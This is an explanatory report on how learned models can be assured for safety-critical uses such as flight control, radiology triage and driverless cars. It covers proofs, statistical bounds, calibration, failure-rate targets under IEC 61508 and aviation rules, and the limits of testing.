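# Trustworthy AI in safety-critical applications: when correctness must be guaranteed and when honest uncertainty is enough

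## Guarantees, uncertainty and safety-critical use

A system is safety-critical when its failure can cause death, injury or serious damage. Examples include flight controls, train brakes, reactor shutdown systems and ventilators. Engineers have strict methods for building such systems. They list the ways the system could do harm, specify what each part must do, and check each part against its specification. Machine learning, in which a developer fits a model to examples instead of writing out its rules, suits these methods badly. Developers still want to use learned models in cars, aircraft and hospitals because the models can do things that nobody knows how to program. Engineers and regulators therefore have to decide what to demand of these models. They want proof of correct behavior for some uses, but for others they accept a model that errs at a known rate, particularly if it signals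 when its output is uncertain.

### An aircraft and a reading list

In September 2021 a neural network steered a 3.8 kg unmanned aircraft, a Skywalker X8, over an airfield in Norway. Fifty times a second, the network took in the aircraft's recent speeds, angles and rotation rates and set its two elevons, the wing flaps that control pitch and roll. Bøhn, Coates and colleagues had trained the network in a simulator, as they describe in *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021). They used reinforcement learning, a method that scores a program on its results and leaves it to find the actions that score well. Three minutes of simulated flight gave enough data, and the final version flew about as well as a standard autopilot, even in heavy gusts.

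In the first flights, the aircraft oscillated so much, mainly in pitch, that the team had to halve the network's outputs to keep it in the air. The simulator had shown no such oscillation. The engineers first suspected that it exaggerated the aircraft's natural damping, but correcting for that helped only somewhat. Retraining with a delay of 100 milliseconds between command and elevon movement, instead of the roughly 10 assumed earlier, nearly eliminated the oscillation.

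The second case comes from Changi General Hospital in Singapore, whose radiologists reported on 145,063 chest X-rays in one year, normally in order of arrival. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of software that looks for ten findings in each image and sorts the images into four levels of urgency, from a collapsed lung at the top to a normal chest at the bottom. A radiologist still read every image. In an earlier test on 20,944 X-rays at the same hospital, the software correctly sorted between 82% and 93% of the images that belonged in a given level. With the software, the average time from the start of a reading session to a finished report fell from 876 minutes to 82. But the software also drafted the reports, so the sorting alone does not explain the reduction.

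The aircraft's network issues fifty commands a second, or 180,000 an hour, and no pilot can review them all. Each command also changes the motion that the network responds to next, so a bad one can start a swing that later ones make worse. The pilot therefore needs assurance that the aircraft will stay stable in any state it is likely to reach, or else a second controller that can take over. Bøhn and colleagues provided the second controller by letting the pilot switch to manual control or the standard autopilot at any moment. The pilot also flew every take-off and landing without the network.

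The US Air Force took similar precautions when machine-learning software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, says such software had been "historically prohibited" because of high risk and a lack of independent control. Safety pilots on board could disengage the software, and an older system monitored more than 200 limits on the aircraft's behaviour, as The Air Current reported.

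The radiologist doesn't need guaranteed correctness, because an image put in the wrong place on the list is delayed but still read. The delay may be serious. A patient whose collapsed lung the software misses could wait longer than when images were read in order of arrival, and a review, *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (2026), describes how to handle such cases as an open question. But a hospital that knows how often this happens can plan for it, for instance by capping how long any image may wait. US regulation follows the same logic. The FDA's *Product Classification* defines a class of software that may rank scans and notify doctors but may pass on nothing else from its analysis (the Singapore product does more than that). For such triage software, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software* requires test results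 with their statistical uncertainty, such as confidence intervals, but not a proof.

A table in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists both flight control and diagnostic imaging as safety-critical. The assurance a system needs depends less on that label than on how quickly an error does harm and whether a person or another device can step in first.

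### Three claims about a model

People easily confuse three claims that a developer can make about a learned model.

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system has a particular property in every case covered by the proof's assumptions, including rare ones. The property comes from a specification, an exact statement of what the system must and must not do. For a small drone, the property might be that it never hits the ceiling, which an engineer can write as a set of permitted positions. A workshop report for the US National Science Foundation, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), cites a family of networks for preventing collisions between unmanned aircraft as a well-known test case for such proofs.

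However, a proof holds only under its assumptions. Someone could have correctly proved that the first version of the X8's network kept the simulated aircraft stable with a 10-millisecond delay, and the real aircraft would still have oscillated. A proof also covers only the property it states. Researchers often prove local robustness, meaning that small changes to an input leave the output unchanged. A network that labelled every X-ray "normal" would be locally robust but would miss every abnormal X-ray.

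A statistical guarantee puts an upper limit on how often a system fails, at a stated level of confidence. A tester draws a sample of cases, counts the failures and calculates a bound ε, so that the tester can say with, for example, 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below ε. This works for systems too complex to prove anything about, and the tester does not need to know how the model reaches its answers. However, the bound is only reliable if future cases resemble the sampled ones, and testing can miss dangerous events too rare to appear in the sample. The bound also describes the cases as a whole, so a radiologist who knows that the software gets one image in ten wrong still does not know which images those are.

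A model with honest uncertainty indicates when it is likely to be wrong in a particular case. It attaches a probability to each answer, and the probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right. For example, nine in ten of the answers given at 90% should be correct. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that is right nine times in ten and attaches 90% to every answer is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in finding the wrong answers. To be useful, the probabilities must also differ between easy cases and hard ones. Testers measure calibration on a sample, so a model that was calibrated in testing may not stay calibrated when the cases change.

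The claims can support one another. The National Academies committee suggested that a component that reliably reports its uncertainty might handle only the cases where that uncertainty is below a set threshold, leaving the rest to other safeguards. Its error rate on the cases it handles would then be much lower. The strictest-looking claim is also not always the best one to design for. Participants in the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* worried that engineers who overestimate the worst case will build overly cautious systems, which could be less safe. For example, a car that brakes hard for every shadow is more likely to be hit from behind.

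All of these claims hold only under certain conditions, which engineers declare as the system's operational domain. A driver-assistance system's domain might be motorways in daylight and good weather. Ideally, the system also detects when the car leaves this domain. But this detection may rely on a learned camera model to spot fog or rain, in which case it is subject to that model's errors.

A model can also lose accuracy through distribution shift, a difference between the cases it was trained or tested on and those it is used on. The National Academies committee distinguished three causes. The training data may cover part of the domain poorly, as when it includes few stop signs in harsh weather. The data may come from a simulator that differs from the world, as happened with the X8. Or the mix of cases may change, as when a model trained at a university hospital is used in a rural one,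 where conditions that were rare in the training data are common.

When a system leaves its domain, its options depend on whether it has a safe state, a condition it can fall back to without harm. The usual example is a stopped train. The Singapore worklist has something close to a safe state, since the hospital can always go back to reading images in order of arrival. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its fallback has to be another working controller.

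### Training data as a specification

In conventional development, each software component has a written specification. If a valve must close above a certain pressure, a reviewer can find the lines of code that close it, and a tester can raise the pressure and check that it closes. Safety engineers organise this work using the V-model. They go down one arm of the V from requirements through design to code, then up the other arm, testing against the requirements. Such software still contains mistakes, but each mistake is in a particular place in the code and breaks a particular requirement, so reviewers and testers have a fair chance of finding it.

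As the National Academies committee put it, the specification for a learned component is a set of training examples. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the network to reduce error on those examples, and no single number corresponds to a requirement that a reviewer could check. The examples cannot cover every possible input, so safety depends on the model behaving sensibly between them, and good scores do not show that it will. For example, one model for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

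Writing a better specification is often impossible for images, because no one knows how to express "there is a car in this picture" as a condition on pixels. A prover therefore has no exact statement to prove, and engineers rely on testing instead. The committee's substitute (Finding 3-4) is to specify how much data is needed and how it must vary, for example in the size, colour and speed of other vehicles.

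Control is better placed in this respect, because much of what a controller must do can be put in numbers. The X8's network was scored in training on keeping roll and pitch within 3 degrees of their targets. This resembles a requirement, but it was only a training score, measured in a simulator. In real flight, the aircraft settled at a small, steady offset from its targets and rolled more slowly to the left than to the right. Bøhn and colleagues traced the slower left roll to the simulator, which overstated the propeller's twisting force, so the network had learned to counteract a stronger force than it met in flight.

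### Uncertainty that more data can and cannot remove

A model's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons, which call for different remedies. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data. Developers can estimate it by training several models and seeing where they disagree, or more crudely by plotting accuracy against the amount of training data. If accuracy is still rising, more examples will help. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noisy measurements, human labelling mistakes, or facts that the sensors do not capture, such as what is around the corner from a car's camera. Collecting more examples of the same kind does not remove it. Better sensors or more careful labelling can reduce some of it, so the National Academies committee advised developers to find its sources before accepting it. Any that remains has to be handled while the system runs.

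The committee's example is a car whose vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. Traditional safety engineering tries to design out uncertainty, but that is not possible here. The sensible response is to act cautiously while gathering more information. The car can slow down and move closer, which may be enough for the system to recognise the object, and at night it could turn up its headlights. If the object is unfamiliar and looks capable of moving, the car should keep well clear of it.

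This works because the car has time to slow down and can do so safely. At 100 km/h it covers the 100 metres in 3.6 seconds, which is long enough to brake. The X8's network had a fiftieth of a second before its next command was due, and the aircraft could not slow down and look again because it needed airspeed to stay up. Reporting high uncertainty could still have helped, but only if it triggered a backup controller that was ready to fly.

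### What the National Academies study found

The committee, chaired by the engineer George Pappas, described the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. It focused on physical systems such as vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, not chatbots. Its Finding 3-1 is that learned components have significant error rates, partly because sensors give an incomplete view and partly because the models are statistical. The best image classifier it cited, from a 2019 paper, labelled 97.0% of a standard benchmark correctly, while designers of safety-critical systems commonly ask for an error rate of one in a billion. Newer models may well do better, but a gain of one or two percentage points would still leave the error rate far above that target.

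Because learned components make errors, decisions that rest on them involve uncertainty, and the system must hedge against it or reduce it, as the car does (Finding 3-2). To do so, it needs calibrated uncertainty estimates from those components (Finding 3-5). Calibration applies to more than labels. For example, if a model predicts a set of places a pedestrian may be heading for and assigns a 99% probability to the true destination being in that set, it should be there 99% of the time.

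Finding 3-7 is the hardest to reconcile with relying on honest uncertainty alone. The validity of learned components rests on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment, particularly for detectors meant to notice unfamiliar objects or a departure from the operational domain. To measure how well a detector spots novelty, engineers need novel examples. They can collect only examples they have thought of, and they will usually want to train on these, after which the examples are no longer novel. If they hold some back for testing, they must assume that these represent the novel cases the system will meet in use. A model can therefore be well calibrated on every case its developers anticipated and still be confidently wrong on an unexpected one.

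The committee's overall conclusion, in Finding 3-8, is that learned components do not yet meet safety-critical standards. Their statistical assumptions give rare events too little weight, and nobody can guarantee that they will perform equally well in every condition they may encounter. Ordinary training lowers the average error, which can mean doing worse in rare situations to do better in common ones. In a webinar on the study, committee member Thomas Dietterich said that machine learning researchers have generally cared about average accuracy and safety engineers about the worst case (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). The committee wants developers to divide the operational domain into scenarios, set an accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where errors do more harm, and collect data until the model meets them.

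In Finding 3-8, the committee calls for components that keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their domain. But it also accepts that learned components will never be perfect, and it asks engineers to reach the required failure rate with parts that cannot reach it themselves. These demands are compatible only if the component's verified accuracy can be modest and the rest of the system makes up the difference, through additional sensors, fault detection or a backup. That puts most of the burden on the design of the surrounding system. The committee does not advocate broad public trust in safety-critical systems with learned components.

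## How the tolerable failure rate is set

Engineers find the failure rate a system must meet by starting from an accident they want to prevent and working backwards to the component. Many industries follow some version of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software.

### From an accident to a failure rate

If a vessel at a chemical plant could burst from excess pressure, engineers first list the ways this could happen, such as a stuck feed valve or a failed cooling pump. They then rate how severe the result would be and how often people would be exposed to it. A burst that would kill anyone in the room is a smaller risk if the room is empty nine-tenths of the time. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's version of the standard, carmakers also rate each hazard's controllability, meaning how easily the driver could still prevent the harm. The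 three ratings together determine how strict the development must be.

Next, someone has to decide how often the accident may happen. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, defines tolerable risk as the level of risk accepted in a given context, based on the current state of the art. No one can calculate that level. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as the upper limit for most workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. Below those limits, it still expects employers to reduce the risk until reducing it further would cost grossly more than it is worth.

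Suppose the plant's owner chooses a stricter limit for its workers, 1 in 10,000 a year. If a worker faces ten hazards like the vessel, each hazard can contribute a tenth of that risk. If the worker is always nearby, the vessel can burst no more than once in 100,000 years on average. At that rate, an industry with 1,000 such vessels would have about one burst a century.

The last step is to divide this allowance among the parts that prevent the accident. Good practice under IEC 61508 is to make the design safer first, for example with a stronger vessel, then to add protective devices, and finally to rely on warnings to users. The standard sorts protective functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). If a function acts only when something goes wrong, and no more than about once a year, its level depends on the chance that it fails when needed. If it works frequently or continuously,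 its level depends on its hourly rate of dangerous failures.

| Level | Used on demand: chance of failure per demand | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
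| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year, so they agree for a function needed about once a year.

### The same model in different positions

Suppose a learned model watches the vessel's sensors and shuts off the feed when it detects a dangerous rise in pressure. Such a rise happens once in 50 years. If the model is the only protection, the vessel bursts whenever the model misses one, so its chance of failure *p* must satisfy

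(1/50) × *p* ≤ 1/100,000

which gives *p* ≤ 1/2,000. That is in the SIL 3 band.

Now the engineers add a relief valve, which works without the model and fails 1 time in 50. The vessel bursts only if both fail:

(1/50) × *p* × (1/50) ≤ 1/100,000

The same model may now fail on 1 demand in 40, which is 50 times the rate allowed before and requires only SIL 1.

This calculation is valid only if the two failures are independent. If the valve also relied on the model's pressure sensor, a faulty sensor could disable both. Suppose the valve therefore failed in one in five of the cases the model missed. Both would then fail on 1 demand in 200, and the vessel would burst once in 10,000 years, ten times too often. An engineer who wants to claim the looser target therefore has to show that the backup has its own sensors, power and logic, and that the situations that make the model fail do not also make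 the backup fail.

The target becomes much stricter if the model controls the feed continuously and nothing else can prevent a burst. One failure in 100,000 years is about 1.1 failures per billion hours, which is at the strict end of SIL 4. Even if there is separate protective equipment that contains no AI, a learned controller can raise the standard that equipment must meet. If the controller caused a dangerous rise in pressure once in five years instead of once in 50, a single protective device would have to fail no more than once in 20,000 demands, which is also SIL 4.

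### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation ties its targets to the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft and the people in it.

| Worst effect | Target per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, usually with loss of the aircraft | Below 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Below 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Below 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Below 1 in 1,000 | D |

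The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation in AMC 25.1309, the certification guidance for large aeroplanes. Past records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of these due to failures of the aircraft's systems. For new designs to do no worse, all their systems together could cause at most one serious accident per 10 million flight hours. The guidance then assumes that an aircraft has about 100 failures that could destroy it, an admittedly arbitrary number, and gives each an equal share of that limit, which is one in a billion per flight hour.

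The target applies to a whole function, so the function's individual parts can be less reliable. On a one-hour flight, two fully independent channels could meet the target if each failed about once in 32,000 hours, because the function is lost only if both fail during the flight. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. A learned flight controller with no backup would therefore be unacceptable on an airliner even if someone could show that it almost never fails, which testing alone can hardly do.

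### Comparison with a human driver

Unlike the chemical vessel, driverless cars do a job that people already do. Regulators can therefore require driverless cars to be at least as safe as a human driver without first deciding how many deaths are tolerable.

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It requires a system to be free of "unreasonable risk", which it defines as more risk than a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle would pose. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The regulation's guidance includes a simple model of an attentive driver for deciding which collisions are preventable. When another car cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. If the modelled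 driver would have avoided the crash, the automated system must avoid it too. A tester can check each scenario separately, without knowing how often people crash.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and British roads safer overall than they would be without these vehicles.

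The Act's standard is hard to turn into a number because accident statistics cover all drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones, and nobody keeps a separate count for the careful and competent. A car that only matched the average would fall short of the standard, but it is unclear by how much. The comparison also has to use similar roads, because a car that drives only on motorways should have fewer crashes per kilometre than the average driver, who also drives in towns. Even then, a car could be safer than human drivers overall but hit more cyclists, and a comparison of totals would not show this.

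The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on accident data for cars, buses and lorries. At an average of 50 km/h, that is one death per 500 million kilometres. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that their vehicles are no more dangerous than comparable transport. The limit is still based on a comparison with human drivers, but it also provides a total to work backwards from, as with the vessel.

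### Why software gets methods instead of a failure rate

Valves wear out, so engineers can estimate how often a given type will fail. Software fails because of human mistakes rather than wear, and it will fail in the same way whenever the same conditions arise. ISO/IEC call this a systematic failure. People can eliminate it only by changing the design or the way they make or operate the system. IEC 61508 therefore lists methods of design and testing instead of requiring developers to calculate the probability that their software contains an error. As the SIL rises, the standard recommends more of these methods and recommends them more strongly. Aviation's assurance levels work in much the same way.

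Many of these methods are not meaningful for learned models. For example, developers of ordinary software measure how much of the code their tests have run. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input runs through all of a neural network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. They work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, which all have an interest in getting such systems certified, but the point holds regardless.

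A model's mistakes are systematic too, since a fixed model usually gives the same wrong answer to the same image. But nobody can list these mistakes in advance and remove them one by one, and difficult images arrive at unpredictable times. The errors therefore look like random failures with a rate, although their cause is different. Even if that rate is measured soundly and entered in the SIL calculation, the standard still requires evidence about development.

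### AI in the general safety standards

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" in its tables of software methods. The standard makes no recommendation for or against the method at SIL 1 and marks it as not recommended at SIL 2 to SIL 4. The entry covers only software that uses AI to correct faults while running, though people sometimes read it as a general ban on AI. A developer may still use a method marked "not recommended" after justifying it and getting the assessor's agreement. According to ISO/IEC, some other standards explicitly forbid AI.

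That report, known as TR 5469, gives developers information but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI controller, and AI tools that help engineers design safety functions. It sorts these uses by their effect on safety:

- Usage level A: the AI is part of the system that performs the safety function, like the model that shuts off the vessel's feed.
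- Usage level B: engineers use AI only while developing that system.
- Usage level C: the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, like a feed controller that makes dangerous pressure rises more frequent.
- Usage level D: the AI is outside the safety function, and separation keeps it from having any effect.

The report also sorts the technology itself into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology does not fully fit those standards, but developers can find other methods to give it the required properties. For Class III, no adequate set of methods is known. A model based on well-understood physics, with few enough parts for an engineer to check, might be in Class I. A large image classifier would fall outside Class I because ISO/IEC expect compliance to be hard to demonstrate where no scientific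 model of the underlying behaviour exists.

TR 5469 compares the risks of these combinations only qualitatively. It doesn't say, for example, that a Class II model is good enough for SIL 2. It also warns that a model that keeps learning in use moves away from the behaviour engineers tested, which undermines their earlier evidence.

The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has three parts. The first will contain requirements for use alongside existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The second gives guidance and the third gives examples. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. Until the requirements are available, a developer who wants to put a learned model into a SIL-rated function has to agree on most of the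 evidence with the assessor case by case.

### AI in aviation rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) classifies AI into four levels by how it shares work with people. At Level 0, the software gathers and analyses information without a link to decisions. At Level 1, it assists a person, for example by suggesting a route. At Level 2, it makes decisions or acts under human oversight, and at Level 3, it operates with little or no real-time human intervention.

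These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to D, which depend on the harm a failure could do. A Level 1 assistant could still contribute to an accident if the crew trusted a wrong suggestion. EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on both the risk and how far people rely on the system. For instance, a software tool may need no approval of its own if someone independently checks all its output, but it does need approval if a safety-related task uses the output unchecked. For much the same reason, the vessel's model could meet a looser standard once it had a relief valve as backup.

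For now, though, EASA is excluding learned components from the most critical uses. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency will initially accept machine learning only at assurance levels C and D, and only if developers train the model offline on labelled examples. A developer cannot claim a lower level just because the learned component is a small part of a larger system. The X8's network would not qualify at any assurance level because it was trained with reinforcement learning.

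EASA's first proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, was published on 10 November 2025 and sets out general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics for AI at Levels 1 and 2. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is meant to apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) scheduled work on these adaptations for the first quarter of 2026, but AVweb still described the proposal as forthcoming in September. In June, EASA (2026) released further draft guidance that adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning. The draft is for exploration and consultation, so it does not yet open those uses to routine approval.

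The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started from individual projects instead. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm. Collins and the FAA chose this network because it is only level D and the pilot decides whether to follow its suggestions. The case shows that a learned component can pass through the existing certification process, but it is weak evidence about flight control, where a wrong output moves the aircraft before anyone reviews it.

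Both agencies have worked on a joint technical standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presents the committee's draft. Developers would still begin with a conventional hazard assessment, and could not use the standard if that assessment put the learned component at level A or B. The first edition also excludes reinforcement learning and models that keep learning while in use.

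The draft shows that the idea of a failure rate for learned software is still unsettled. The slides describe a deployed model as either correct or incorrect, like ordinary code, but they also equate its safety with performance above a threshold and an accepted amount of error. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks the draft puts too much weight on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished one. It wants requirements for properties such as the model's expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, and how much that output changes when the input changes slightly. Engineers cannot determine how often a model fails from a record of careful development alone. The FAA's approach would at least give them something to use in a risk calculation.

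The standard, ED-324, has not been published yet. In August 2025, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, the European working group's page, now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and gives June 2027 as the expected date for a separate document on reinforcement learning.

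## What testing and field experience can establish

The most direct way to find out how often a system fails is to run it many times and count the failures. A good system may not fail at all during the test, in which case its failure rate lies between zero and an upper limit that depends on how much testing it has passed.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound, a tester looks for the value of *p* at which a perfect run would have only a 5% chance:

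(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that.

This amount of testing is manageable for the model that shuts off the chemical vessel's feed. If the model is the only protection, it must fail on no more than 1 demand in 2,000, so it has to pass 6,000 tests in a row. With the relief valve as an independent backup, 120 tests are enough. Dangerous pressure rises happen once in 50 years, so the engineers have to simulate them. The resulting bound on the failure rate holds for the real plant only if the simulated rises resemble real ones.

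Driving needs much more testing. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation started from the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its own rate is lower. That would take a hundred test cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

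### Why one in a billion is out of reach

Aviation's target for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per flight hour, would take 3 billion failure-free hours to demonstrate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a 10-hour mission. A system that just met it would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once could expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. With ten copies the expected wait is 114,000 years, and Butler and Finelli noted that testers can rarely afford more than ten because such systems are so expensive.

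A reliability-growth model uses the failures seen during debugging to predict how reliable a program will be once the latest bug is fixed. Butler and Finelli applied this approach to data from six programs and found that reaching the required reliability would still take too long to be practical. Over six stages of debugging, one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after engineers had removed 23 bugs, but the last bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For the other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the trend holds far beyond the data.

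Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why debugging slows down like this. Bugs that cause frequent failures turn up first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. Between the 40th and 130th failures of one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

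Redundancy would solve the problem if the redundant parts failed independently. That is often a reasonable assumption for hardware that wears out, but identical copies of a program contain identical bugs. Engineers have therefore asked separate teams to write different versions from the same specification, so that the system can take the majority answer. Suppose three versions each run once a second and give a wrong answer once in a million runs. If their errors are independent, two versions will be wrong together only about once in 93 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that if independence isn't assumed, the system's chance of failing in any given hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

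Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People working separately can make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to fail on it too. Similarly, two neural networks trained by different teams may both miss a pedestrian in fog because the image contains little useful information.

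Testing can reveal strong dependence between versions, but it cannot rule out a weaker dependence that still matters. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and a pair fails together once in 10 million hours. If the versions failed independently, the pair would fail together only once in 10 billion hours. A test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent even though the real rate of joint failure was a thousand times higher than independence would imply.

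Butler and Finelli allow that testing can reach extreme targets in one case, when the system receives inputs rarely and testers can run each input quickly. A controller that takes ten inputs a second handles 360,000 of them in a 10-hour mission, and any one could expose a bug. If a system took one input a day and each test lasted a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would fall from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. At one input a month, it would be 16 days. These figures are optimistic, because systems that receive inputs rarely usually do more work on each one, and someone has to determine whether each answer is right. The exception doesn't help with flight control, where inputs arrive at least ten times a second.

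### What earlier evidence can add

Testers usually know something about a system before they start. They may know that its developers have done good work before or that its design is simple. Bayesian statistics lets them express this knowledge as a probability before the test and update it with the results. Littlewood and Strigini used this approach to ask by how much such knowledge could shorten the testing.

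They began with an observer who has no prior opinion about the failure rate. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the system will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

So a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To expect an even chance of a billion more hours, an observer must first see a billion hours without failure. Strong prior beliefs can reduce the testing needed, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. In one of their examples, an observer who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours after testing for only 1,000 must believe the system is roughly that reliable before the test begins.

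That belief needs its own evidence. One possible source is the developer's record with similar products. If a method has produced *n* systems and all of them met the target, an observer with no other information should put the chance that the next one meets it at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing the target. Even this estimate is optimistic, because developers seldom have measurements showing that the earlier products reached such extreme reliability. A mathematical proof can be stronger evidence, as far as its assumptions hold. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining several kinds of evidence raises confidence somewhat, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed.

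Engineers may still be able to build extremely reliable systems. The Bell telephone switches, which contained complex software, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. But engineers could know this only after very many installed copies had been in operation. Littlewood and Strigini therefore suggested designing plants and vehicles so that no software has to be that reliable. They cited British nuclear guidance under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Showing that rate takes 30,000 failure-free demands, which is a large but feasible test for a shutdown system.

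More recent Bayesian work aims to collect more evidence and use it better. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, start from the idea of running a learned component in shadow mode, where it processes real inputs but its outputs control nothing. A car maker could collect millions of cases this way without endangering anyone. But the evidence is more useful for a camera model than for a controller. A pedestrian detector's camera records the same street whether or not the car uses the detector's output. If the X8's network ran in shadow mode while the autopilot flew, its inputs would never include the oscillation that its own commands caused.

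### The driverless-car record

Driverless taxis have now covered about as many miles as Kalra and Paddock asked for. Waymo, the Alphabet company that operates most of them in the United States, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below follow from its published figures. The 95% intervals use the standard formula for rare events and treat the human rate as exactly known.

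| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% (74–94%) |

Waymo compares its cars with all drivers of passenger vehicles in the same counties, on roads other than freeways. It takes those drivers' crashes from police records and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. Because people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police, it also adjusts the human injury figures upward, except those for serious injuries. The count of three serious crashes could still rise, since Waymo lists a case as unknown until it obtains the police report.

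Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of this comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Waymo summarised the results as 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer pedestrian injuries. The larger dataset shows almost exactly the same reductions.

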